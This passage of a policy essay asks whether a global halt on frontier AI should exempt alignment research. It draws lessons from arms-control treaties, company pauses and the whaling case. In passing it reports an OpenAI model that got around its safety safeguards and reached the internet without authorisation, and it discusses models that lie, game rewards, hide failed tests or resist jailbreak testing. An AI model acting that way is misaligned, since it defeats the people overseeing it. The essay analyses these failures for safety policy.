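| Clear Vision | The CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet-designed biological bomblet | The copy had no fuse, and the CIA feared that such bombs were for sale | The treaty's ban on delivery devices has no exception for defence |
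| Bacchus | A Pentagon agency built a small production plant from commercial equipment | It wanted to know whether anyone could detect such a plant, and made only harmless substitutes | The same plant could have produced a real agent |
| Jefferson | The Pentagon planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reported | It wanted to test whether the American vaccine worked against the strain | A vaccine-resistant agent may have no peaceful use in any quantity |

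In International Information Programs' *Transcript* (2001), Pentagon spokeswoman Victoria Clarke defended the projects. She said that the convention allows small quantities of a known agent for defensive study, and that government lawyers had reviewed the work. She also said that nobody had yet begun to develop the anthrax strain.

Other lawyers disagreed, including a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who called the government's reading a "gross misrepresentation" (Brugger, *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*).

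Enemark thinks Clear Vision is the most likely of the three to have broken the treaty. The exception for peaceful purposes in Article I applies to biological agents. A separate paragraph bans weapons and equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict" and has no such exception. He argues that a rifle is still designed as a weapon even if someone intends to stir paint with it. James Leonard, who led the American delegation in the convention's negotiations, supported this reading. He reasoned that if countries could make delivery devices for defence, they could build every component of a weapon and call it protection. The American statute on biological weapons, however, exempts delivery systems with a protective purpose.

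Project Jefferson is easier to defend, because the Russian scientists had published their results, so the threat was known. Enemark, who treats the project as completed, thinks the fairer reading of the treaty would probably permit it. He objects more strongly to creating new pathogens to study them, since planners can imagine endless threats that no enemy has developed. The CIA had a rule against this, which required credible intelligence that an adversary was developing a particular weapon. According to Zanders and colleagues, Clear Vision did not meet that condition.

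The secrecy did at least as much damage as the projects. The United States had declared much of its other biodefence work in detail, but not these projects, although Jefferson was still only a plan. According to the Acronym Institute, some allies were privately angry and would have said so publicly if the 11 September attacks hadn't followed a week later. A European official quoted by Brugger expected the disclosures to make it easier for other countries to pass off suspicious work as biodefence.

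The line between defensive and offensive research had also moved without any change to the convention. In 1989 the commander of a US Army biodefence institute told the Senate that the convention prohibited research to make microbes more dangerous. By the mid-2000s, according to Enemark, several American agencies were doing or planning such research and considered it defensive.

American officials may well have been sincere about all three projects, but they had no way to prove it. Even when President Nixon sincerely gave up biological weapons in 1969, the Soviet scientists who worked on them assumed he was lying, as one of them, Ken Alibek, later recalled. The chemical convention handles this problem better because inspectors compare amounts, places and declarations with a government's stated purpose, and don't have to judge its real intentions.

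### Does the comparison hold for alignment research?

The Schedule 1 limits work because the harm a chemical weapon can do depends on how much of it there is. A tonne of nerve agent is very dangerous, but armies that planned to fight with chemical weapons stored thousands of tonnes, and testing a mask takes far less than a tonne. A new training method has no comparable quantity to limit. A few pages can describe it completely, and researchers can often develop one on a handful of chips. Alignment research is closer to biology, where a small sample can grow and governments have not agreed on quantity limits.

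Protective work on chemical weapons produces something separate from the weapon. A defence laboratory can give every soldier a mask and keep its nerve agent locked up. Some safety research is similar. A team can test a filter against a dangerous model and release only the filter. But alignment techniques usually change the model itself, so the protective product may be the more capable model. With InstructGPT, OpenAI couldn't have given its customers the safety benefit of RLHF without also giving them the more useful model.

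A protective product can raise suspicion even when it is separate from the weapon. Enemark notes that a rival could see a vaccine as preparation for an attack, because it would protect the attacker's own troops. A government might likewise suspect that another country's research on monitoring AI agents was preparation for deploying many more of them.

Chemicals are also much easier to keep track of than information. When a laboratory ships a kilogram of nerve agent, it has a kilogram less, and it can destroy what remains after an experiment. Researchers who send someone a model's weights keep the original. They can delete a test model at the end of a project, but they will still know how they trained it. Adding up quantities can therefore reveal that 400 grams of a chemical are missing, but not that someone has stolen a copy of an algorithm.

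Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero notes that Schedule 1 chemicals have very few peaceful uses, whereas companies often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities for industry, under looser controls. A frontier AI model could be as dangerous as a Schedule 1 chemical and as commercially useful as a Schedule 3 one. A company would then have far more to gain from claiming a protective purpose for research on the model than a chemical company would from a licence to make nerve agents.

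The treaties also have different goals. The chemical convention permits defence against weapons that its members have given up for good and are not trying to make safe. Scher and colleagues want a halt that governments could lift once developers know how to build superintelligence safely. Alignment researchers would be working toward that point, so they might need to study abilities that no existing model has. A rule like the CIA's, which allowed only research on known threats, would let a team reproduce a failure someone has already seen but stop it from investigating what a more capable model might do.

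### What AI regulators could copy

Large AI computing clusters, like chemical plants, occupy fixed sites, and governments can require their owners to declare them. Inspectors could also make a calculation close to the one chemical inspectors make, by comparing a cluster's capacity with the computing time that each declared project had used. For example, at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 160 H100s running all year could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

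The records would have to be very accurate. If the owner couldn't account for 20% of the year's capacity, that gap could hide a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft treaty normally allows. A gap of only 0.2% could hide a run of 10^22 FLOP, which might be enough to test a restricted method.

| In the chemical convention | For AI research | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declared facilities | A register of large clusters and the projects that use them | Work on a few chips |
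| Limits on quantity | A yearly computing budget for each project | Ideas that need little computation |
| Production plans 90 days in advance | Advance notice of methods, training data and rewards | Unexpected discoveries |
| Types of chemical consistent with the purpose | A comparison of the data and rewards with the stated aim | Capability gains that the safety aim really requires |
| Notice before transfers | Records of everyone who receives a model's weights | Whatever researchers remember or publish |

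AI companies would probably raise the same objection the United States did in 2001, that full declarations reveal secrets and exceptions give violators places to hide. The objection is serious because an AI company's training methods may be worth more than anything an inspector could learn at Porton Down. Confidential inspection would reduce the risk, but inspectors would still have to learn some of the industry's most valuable methods.

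Regulators shouldn't copy every detail of the chemical convention, which requires declarations for small protective projects but not for other small projects. If AI rules treated small safety projects the same way, a university group could face more paperwork than a start-up trying to build better agents. Closer supervision makes more sense when a team relies on a safety purpose to do something that the general rule forbids.

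The word "types" may be more useful for AI than "quantities". For example, the stated purpose of the company's "honest agents" project is a model that reports its own mistakes. That requires rewards for accurate reports but doesn't obviously require rewards for finished jobs. If an inspector found rewards for finished jobs in the training code, the company would have to explain them. The inspector could raise this before training began, when nobody knew how capable the model would become.

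But suppose the company rewarded only accurate reports, and the model completed three times as many jobs because it had learned to notice its mistakes. The project would then genuinely pass the purpose test. If governments wanted to prevent a capability gain of that size, they would also need a limit on capability that applied whatever the research was for.

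## When a safety label covers other work

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a purpose test for its own research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical account of the plan.

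The exemption is reasonable because a new model may be the best available tool for finding flaws in itself or in the company's security. But the exemption also gives staff who want to use the model a reason to describe their work as safety research.

### The wording of the waiting period

Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period. The mathematician Olle Häggström quotes both versions in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

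| | Anthropic's pledge | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Models covered | Each one that advances the frontier | Frontier models with significantly greater capabilities |
| Forbidden use | Research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" | Use "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" |
| Who can lengthen it | Anthropic | A "qualified agency" |

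The two versions define the forbidden use differently. "Aimed at" refers to purpose, while "to enhance" could refer to purpose or effect. Suppose a team uses the new model to build a better grader for honest answers, and the grader also makes the next model better at mathematics. The pledge would allow this, but the law might not. Amodei may not have intended the difference, but legislators would have to choose whether to restrict purpose or effect.

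Somebody also has to decide which projects count as safety work. According to Tech Trenches, the essay suggests that an evaluator could decide, but it doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days or recording which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could easily keep such a record, because it controls the computers the model runs on.

Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators inside the company. Mowshowitz doubts they can see enough. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect intellectual property.

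### How much time 14 days buys

METR estimated that Anthropic's models now improve 1.9 times as fast as before, which gives a rough idea of how far the waiting period sets the company back. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause.

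Both figures are uncertain. The index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because a faster researcher doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

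Anthropic can keep using its older models while it waits. If the waiting period lasts w days, research proceeds at pace v_wait during it, and the new model would have allowed pace v_new, then

delay = w · (1 − v_wait / v_new)

In the first case below, the older models allow 90% of the new pace. In the second, Anthropic loses all the extra speed that METR attributes to AI, so its pace falls from 1.9 times the earlier rate to about 1.2 times (1 + 0.2 × 0.9).

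| Waiting period | Delay if older models are 90% as good | Delay if all the extra speed from AI is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 days | 5 days |
| 60 days | 6 days | 23 days |
| 90 days | 9 days | 34 days |

Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, which he considers a pitiful offer from a company that could stop altogether. He calls his assumptions optimistic, and the table supports this, since six waiting periods would delay the company by about eight days in the first case and a month in the second.

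Amodei would reply that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he also argues even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Testers could use the two-week delay to look for dangerous behaviour, which would be useful even if the delay itself was trivial.

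A longer wait would give companies more reason to mislabel projects to get the exemption. A company has little reason to do this if it would otherwise lose a day or two, but a much stronger one if it would lose a month, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, as Mathur notes in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

### What other pauses stopped

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026, and the pauses covered different work. In August it stopped "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it paused training again after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model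 training, urges AI guardrails*. The Press Trust of India quoted the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. The table's last column is an interpretation of how each company described its own pause.

| Pause | What stopped | What could continue |
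|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning on the latest models, and one large planned run | Pretraining, and smaller reinforcement learning runs for other purposes |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and inference with tools, for the most capable models | Less capable models, and work without tools |
| Anthropic, delay to pretraining | The start of one pretraining run | All other research |
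| Anthropic, waiting period | Capability research with the new model | Safety research with the new model, and capability research with older ones |

OpenAI's September pause is the hardest limit to evade by relabelling, because it depends on the model and the activity, and calling an experiment "alignment" doesn't change whether it uses tools. But the pause also covers evaluation, so a safety team couldn't rerun the model with tools to study how it had escaped its restrictions. That is tolerable for a few weeks after an incident, but in a halt lasting decades it would greatly hinder safety research.

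Anthropic's pretraining delay involves a single event, which an inspector could easily verify. But as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company saw the original November date. The Tech Trenches author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

### Relabelling, side effects and shared tools

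The simplest way to misuse a safety exemption is to lie about a project's purpose. A capability team that isn't allowed to use the new model to tune a training algorithm could rename the project "training stability for safer models". An evaluator who read only the description might approve it, but one who read the code could see which score the team was trying to raise. Written reports are a weaker check than code. Mowshowitz, who supports requiring companies to report on the risks of their models, doesn't know how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game.

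Researchers can cause the same problem even when they are honest about their aims. Christiano developed RLHF for safety reasons, and it helped to make chatbots commercially valuable. A more recent example is METR's study of Anthropic, which was meant to inform the public about a risk. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the company's redactions by arguing that describing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Looking for bad intentions would not help here, because a safety study can contain valuable capability information even when everyone involved is honest.

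Tools can also pass from a safety team to a capability team after the safety project ends. During the 14 days, a safety team could use the new model to write training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives rewards), graders that score the results, and software to run both. On the fifteenth day, the capability team could start using them all. The pledge, as Häggström quotes it, limits what the new model may work on but not how its output may be used.

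Anthropic's plans show how much safety and capability work overlap. Mathur reports that the company moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. It is improving its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to make models better aligned. To improve security, it is also replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude. There is no sign that Anthropic is using any of this as cover for capability work. But the next model will learn from those environments and data, and the staff may well return to their old teams.

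An evaluator who reads the code can catch a capability project that has been renamed as safety work. Projects that raise capability substantially as a side effect call for a limit on those gains, whatever their purpose. Capability teams can also use graders and environments built for safety work, so a company would need to record who receives each one and get approval before a capability team uses it.

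### Automated alignment research

The exemption allows a new model to start work on alignment immediately. That work requires mostly the same skills as capability research, because the model has to write training code, run experiments and interpret the results. OpenAI doesn't plan to separate the two kinds of research. According to The Indian Express, the company hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028 that is able to "further progress on deep learning and alignment".

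A company can't easily remove a model's ability to do capabilities research while keeping its ability to do safety research, but it can control what the model works on. People assign most of the work, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions at Anthropic would soon matter more. As long as people write the requests, an evaluator can read a sample to see what they asked for.

This gets harder once an AI system chooses its own experiments. Suppose a company tells an agent to make a model less deceptive, and the agent tries 1,000 variations of a training method. Thirty of them also raise the model's coding score. The agent has followed its instructions, but the company now has thirty leads for capability research that it didn't ask for.

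One remedy is to let the agent work only in a closed computing cluster, on older models, and to release only the results that bear on the stated question. Anthropic already has highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models, though it built them to prevent theft. The same isolation could stop the thirty leads from reaching the capability teams. But it would also stop useful code from reaching other alignment researchers, and the reviewers who decided what to release would need considerable expertise.

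AI assistance may also change which safety projects get done. METR measured the acceleration on well-specified tasks. If models help most where a computer can score the result, they will speed up work on mathematical graders more than research on questions such as whether a model has hidden aims. Graders are also the safety tools that capability teams can most easily reuse. An exemption for automated safety research could therefore raise capability more than past safety research did.

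### Japan's research whaling

In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, a case Australia brought against Japan in 2010, the International Court of Justice had to judge whether a whaling programme was for scientific research, as Japan claimed. Members of the International Whaling Commission had suspended commercial whaling in the 1980s, but the 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan had issued such permits since 2005 for the programme, called JARPA II.

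JARPA II's yearly targets were about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. An earlier Japanese programme with similar aims had killed about 400 minke whales a year. By the time of the judgment in March 2014, Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II. It had killed only 18 fin whales in the programme's first seven seasons, and no humpbacks. Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine minke whales and didn't address the programme's objectives.

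The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives, and didn't try to establish what Japanese officials wanted. They accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research, and that selling the meat did not by itself make the permits illegal. But the research aims alone had to justify the scale of the killing, whatever other motives officials might have. The Court found by 12 votes to 4 that they did not, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

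Sample size was central to the decision. Japan hadn't explained clearly why it needed 850 minke whales, or seriously examined whether methods that don't kill whales could replace some of the sampling. It blamed the small catches partly on sabotage by activists, but also maintained that these catches had produced useful results. If so, it was hard to see why the targets had to be so high.

### The same test for an alignment project

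Suppose a company under a halt applies for an exemption to train coding agents to admit their failures. Its stated aim is to learn whether rewarding these admissions makes agents hide fewer failed tests. The company wants to train its largest model on 500,000 programming jobs, with no end date.

A reviewer can first work out how much evidence the aim requires. Suppose agents now conceal 20% of their failures and the company hopes to reduce this to 15%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

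n = 7.84 · (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

failed jobs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of concealment. This comes to about 900 per group. Training takes more jobs than measurement does, but in the company's pilot study, on a smaller model, concealment stopped falling after 20,000.

| What the Court examined | JARPA II | The invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Twice the minke whales of the earlier programme | 25 times the training jobs that the pilot needed |
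| Less harmful methods | Little sign that Japan had studied them | No test of a smaller model, beyond the pilot, or of a separate monitor |
| Plan and practice | Catches far below target, but no change to the targets | Check the records after each stage |
| Time frame | No end date | No end date |
| Results | Two papers on other questions | Ask for results on concealment before approving more training |

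The project fails as designed. The company could still get approval for 20,000 jobs on a mid-sized model, then apply again if concealment turned out to be different in larger ones. As with the whale meat, the possibility that it might sell a better coding agent wouldn't by itself decide whether the project qualifies. The company would have to show that it needed the other 480,000 jobs to answer its question about concealment.

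This test works best against relabelling. It would help less with a small project that unexpectedly doubled a model's output, because the project's design could be reasonable.

Review also has to come earlier than it did in the whaling case. The International Court of Justice ruled more than eight years after JARPA II began, too late to undo the killing. Japan then designed a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, and in 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. An AI company could likewise return with a smaller project under the same safety label, and reviewers would have to assess that project from the start.

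### Honest work under suspicion

Judge Owada, one of the four dissenters, thought the Court should have presumed Japan's good faith and left the scientific judgement to the government that issued the permits. Alignment researchers could make a similar complaint. Most people who say they work on safety do, and a reviewer who distrusts the label will stop some of them by mistake.

Even a fairly accurate reviewer may stop more honest projects than mislabelled ones. Suppose that 20 of 200 applications are mislabelled, and that a reviewer flags 80% of those and 15% of the honest ones, which makes 16 mislabelled projects and 27 honest ones. Refusing all 43 would do honest researchers considerable harm, but asking the 43 teams for their code and a smaller design would harm them much less.

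Suspicion could also discourage researchers from reporting side effects. Mowshowitz values AI companies' risk reports because they often contain facts that embarrass the companies. Companies would have less reason to include such facts if reviewers used every admission against them. Christiano published an estimate of how much his safety work had sped up AI. If he could have lost permission to continue that work by publishing the estimate, he would have had a strong reason to withhold it.

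## What a ban would cost alignment research

Supporters of a halt want to give researchers time to learn how to build superintelligence safely. If the halt also restricts alignment research, researchers may get the time but be unable to use much of it. The argument against such a ban has four steps:

1. Alignment research needs capable models.
2. Researchers have to train or modify those models, not only use them.
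3. A ban would stop some of this work and discourage more of it.
4. The ban would therefore delay the knowledge that governments need before they can safely end it.

### Do researchers need frontier models?

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, argues in *The Checklist* (2024) that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. If Anthropic couldn't find enough computing power, botched a large pretraining run or missed a major new method, it would lose most of its opportunity to contribute. He therefore thinks that staying close to the frontier is perhaps the company's top priority for now, subject to demanding safety constraints.

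Much of this argument applies to a company competing with others. Under a global halt, no rival would pull ahead of Anthropic. Bowman also expects most of the necessary safety work to happen before AI can replace people in all remote jobs, so his plan doesn't imply that only much stronger models are worth studying.

A better reason for wanting capable models is that weaker ones may not show the most important failures. Scher and colleagues expect far harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced capability levels, where humanity couldn't recover from a mistake. They see this as a reason to stop, but it also means researchers under a halt couldn't observe the problems they most needed to solve. Methods that work on small models may also fail on large ones. Scher notes that people in the industry often find this with ideas for improving capability, and there is no obvious reason alignment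 methods would be different.

Alignment researchers still have plenty to work on in existing models. Scher and colleagues point out that developers haven't managed to stop their models from lying to users, exploiting flaws in their rewards or giving in to jailbreaks. They cite these failures as evidence that the field isn't on track, and they don't propose a research programme for existing models. But researchers could spend years on these problems without a stronger model. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Five years might reduce the risk substantially, but it might not be enough.

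Yudkowsky and Soares reportedly think people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence and should first enhance human intelligence, for example by uploading (copying a human brain into software). The report comes from a 2024 blog post quoted in an essay on restraining AI development by Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, very little would be lost by banning most alignment research. Carlsmith adds that Yudkowsky has elsewhere supported interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

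Carlsmith rejects this plan. He expects biological enhancement to take more than a decade, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. The enhanced researchers might also eventually have to study real AI systems, and governments would then face the same question. Carlsmith sees alignment research on real systems as the key goal of restraint. He includes research done by AI, because human researchers are few and slow, and a halt that relied on them alone might have to last much longer. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level AI could solve alignment quickly, or that anyone could be confident it was trying to.

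The value of existing models also depends on when a halt begins, because a later halt would leave researchers with more capable models to study. But if one of those models could cause a catastrophe just by running, Scher and colleagues would want governments to control its use as well as its training. Alignment researchers could then lose access to the model they most wanted to study.

### How much computing power the experiments take

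Many alignment experiments change a model only slightly or not at all. In probing, researchers record a model's internal activity while it reads text, then train a small classifier on the recordings, for example to detect when the model is lying. Researchers also train models with deliberate flaws, such as hiding mistakes, to test whether a monitor catches the flaws.

The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models, including some trained with more compute than it would allow for any new model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Their developers have released the weights, so anyone could keep studying these two models. To study closed models, outside researchers would need the company's cooperation.

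RLHF takes more computing power than probing. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the 60 petaflop/s-days of InstructGPT's largest reinforcement learning run come to

60 × 10^15 × 86,400 = 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP

The draft's limit on post-training, which applies to this run, is about 19 times the run's size. OpenAI could have done the run without approval, but a run twice as large would need approval, and one 20 times as large would be illegal.

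The table compares this run with other common experiments. The estimates assume six operations per parameter per token in training, and two when a model only processes text.

| Experiment | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s | Rule on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens | 1.4 × 10^18 | Under 2 minutes | Free |
| Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^19 | 44 minutes | Free |
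| Making it deliberately flawed with 1 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^20 | 7 hours | Free |
| RLHF at the scale of InstructGPT | 5.2 × 10^21 | 4 days | Free |
| Pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens | 5.9 × 10^21 | 4 days | Free |
| Pretraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10^23 | 14 months | Approval, monitoring and approved methods only |
| RLHF at 20 times the scale of InstructGPT | 1.0 × 10^23 | 11 weeks | Ban |

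The computing limits would not affect most of these experiments. They would mainly hinder researchers who want to know whether a result holds at a larger scale. A team could show in a four-day run that a new form of RLHF makes a model more honest, but it couldn't test the method in a run 20 times as long. In pretraining, a team could use the smaller model to test a new way of filtering out dangerous material, but it would need approval from the Coalition Technical Body (CTB) before using the method on the larger one.

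Pretraining studies could also reach the limits sooner than the table suggests. Researchers usually compare several versions of a model, and under the draft, a training run can be a "large-scale hyperparameter search", in which a team trains many versions with different settings. If officials added up the versions, two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model would be enough to require approval.

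Monitoring could also disrupt research on deliberately flawed models. The CTB can order a pause in a monitored run if it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, and a team that trains a model to deceive its overseers is trying to produce such behaviour. Most of these experiments would avoid the problem by staying below 10^22 FLOP, but a team training a large test model would need to reach an understanding with inspectors in advance.

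Capability researchers work at the same small scale. Half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each took no more than about 10^21 FLOP, less than InstructGPT's RLHF run. A computing limit low enough to stop that work would stop much alignment research too. The draft therefore relies on Article VIII, which could apply to any experiment in the table that tests a new training method. Most of the harm to alignment research would come from how officials interpret that article.

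### Lawful research that a ban could discourage

A law can also stop research that it doesn't forbid. Scientists may avoid a subject because they aren't sure what the law allows, and universities and funders may avoid it because they don't want the trouble.

There is little evidence on how large this effect would be. Scher estimates that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level if governments made it a crime, perhaps with prison sentences. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. Carlsmith also expects a serious domestic ban to be a strong deterrent, and points to existing bans on some biological and chemical weapons research. Both are writing about work that the law would forbid, and neither estimates how many people would give up lawful alignment research.

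Some of the deterrent would probably reach alignment researchers anyway, because they have the same skills as capability researchers. Scher classes an organisation as high-risk if its lawful work resembles restricted research or if it has the expertise to do such research. Almost any good alignment team would qualify. Among the 28 ways of checking compliance that he catalogues, several would affect such a team every day:

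- auditors who work full-time inside the organisation
- monitoring software on staff computers
- registration of research plans before work starts
- official review of papers before publication

Governments might also interview researchers, test them with lie detectors and run sting operations to find people willing to join a secret project. Scher warns that some of these measures may turn out undesirable. A talented engineer who could earn as much in another field might well decide that working on alignment isn't worth the scrutiny.

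A ban would also give companies less reason to pay for alignment research. Bowman wants alignment methods that are cheap and general enough to deploy widely, partly because Anthropic has to stay in business. If companies couldn't release stronger models, they would lose that motive for developing new methods, and governments or charities would have to replace the money.

But a ban would also leave many capability researchers without lawful work in their field, and some of them could move to alignment. At OpenAI in 2022, for example, 15 of the 100 or so capability researchers could have replaced half of the alignment researchers. Lawful alignment research could therefore grow overall if someone funded the jobs and the rules made clear what work was allowed. Neither Scher's percentage nor any other evidence here shows that it would shrink.

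### The conditions for lifting a halt

Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for ending their agreement open, but suggest four that governments might require:

- a strong alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems
- an established consensus about which methods would align a superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous AI
- a globally monitored project to develop AI with due caution

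Half of these conditions depend on alignment research. If the agreement stopped that research, nobody could build up the record or reach the consensus, and governments could end the halt only by dropping the conditions, which they might do under pressure. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project builds superintelligence and the risk of ending the agreement to build it themselves. Without that research, they would make the choice knowing little more about alignment than they do now.

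*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how eight earlier agreements end, including nuclear treaties and the Paris Agreement on climate change. None lists specific conditions for ending once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a country can leave early. Negotiators would therefore have no precedent for a condition such as "alignment is solved".

Finke considers several ways to make such a condition testable. Governments could require a model that exceeds a certain level of capability and gives no harmful answers when well-paid testers try to break its safeguards. Such tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are. In one test Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system, and none got harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people did so within five days.

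If the test requires a more capable model than any that exists, the halt forbids researchers to build it. If existing models are capable enough, passing gives little evidence about superintelligence. Governments could raise the computing limit in stages and require new evidence at each one, so that researchers study each slightly stronger model before anyone builds the next. Finke and Carlsmith both have something similar in mind. Rival governments would still have to show each other that evidence, and Carlsmith worries that a country wouldn't want to reveal its most valuable methods to a competitor's inspectors.

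Finke recommends a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions. If governments couldn't agree on them, they could extend the term by two years or let the agreement end. This would let everyone see how the restrictions affected safety research before settling the conditions. But companies could spend any fixed term preparing to race as soon as it ended.

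Very strict conditions also have a drawback, because delaying safe superintelligence could leave other risks in place for longer. Carlsmith assumes, for the sake of argument, that something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic, has a 0.1% chance each year of destroying civilisation's future, and that safe superintelligence would remove this risk. Another year of waiting is then worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

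Whether it is easy depends on how fast alignment research advances. Suppose the risk from misaligned AI is 20% when the halt begins. The table compares research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year with research that a ban has slowed to 2%. Apart from Carlsmith's 0.1%, the numbers are invented.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after 5 years | Waiting stops being worthwhile after | Risk at that point |
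|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.8% | 28 years | 1% |
| 2% | 18.1% | 69 years | 5% |

With slower research, the halt lasts more than twice as long and still ends with five times the risk. The five-year column may matter more, because Carlsmith doubts that governments could keep up a halt for decades. Slow research would waste almost all of a short halt.

### Safety research and the stability of a pause

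Alignment research could also affect whether governments keep to a halt. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models a three-year pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. Computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret project catches up faster the later it starts. A project begun at the start of the pause would need 12 months, but one begun two years later would need only 5.7 months.

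The other country has to discover the project and respond within that time. As the time shrinks, it needs more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. Gan's conditions imply that the shortest response time at which both countries would still cooperate is

w = η · ln((T − R) / (C − R)) / (C − R)

where C is what a country gains from cooperating, R what it gains from an open race, T what it gains from a successful secret project, and η the cost of monitoring. Gan sets C = 2.5, R = 1, T = 3.2 and η = 27. That makes w 6.9 months, and the pause can last until month 18.9.

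Gan then adds a verified promise that the second country will do as much safety research as the first. In his simulations this cuts the chance of a catastrophe during the pause by 32%. Cooperation becomes more valuable, so C rises and w falls. The last row of the table applies the same formula to the opposite case, where restrictions hold back safety research and the risk rises to 15%.

| Case | Risk if both countries cooperate | C | w | Pause can last until |
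|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched safety research | 6.8% | 2.6 | 5.4 months | Month 25.5 |
| Gan's starting case | 10% | 2.5 | 6.9 months | Month 18.9 |
| Safety research held back | 15% | 2.35 | 9.8 months | About month 8 |

The dates aren't forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the 10% risk as illustrations. Checking the safety research would also add to the cost of monitoring, and the benefit disappears if it adds more than 27%. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, since a government has more reason to stay in a pause that is making it safer.

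Gan also simulates a 12-month pause by the leading country while the other keeps racing. Without a pause, the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. It falls to 71% if the leader stops safety research along with capability research, and to 29% if the leader puts its research computing into safety instead. The gap between 71% and 29% depends on the assumption that the danger ends once one country has safely built AI that outperforms top human experts. If the other country's project stays dangerous after that, safety research during the pause makes little difference. The chance of a catastrophe is then 99% without a pause, 96% if the leader stops all research, and 94% if it puts its research computing into safety.

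Gan's model also assumes that safety research never speeds up capability. That may be reasonable for probing, but RLHF is a counterexample. If the shared safety research let a secret project catch up two months sooner, the pause in the first row of the table could last only until about month 17, which is worse than with no promise of safety research.

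## Licensing safety research under a general limit

Governments could license safety research instead of banning all research that raises capability or giving safety work a blanket exemption. With a licensed exemption, the law restricts a type of research by default, and a regulator approves particular projects on stated conditions. A blanket exemption lets anyone who does safety research start without asking, and officials step in only if they suspect that the work is something else.

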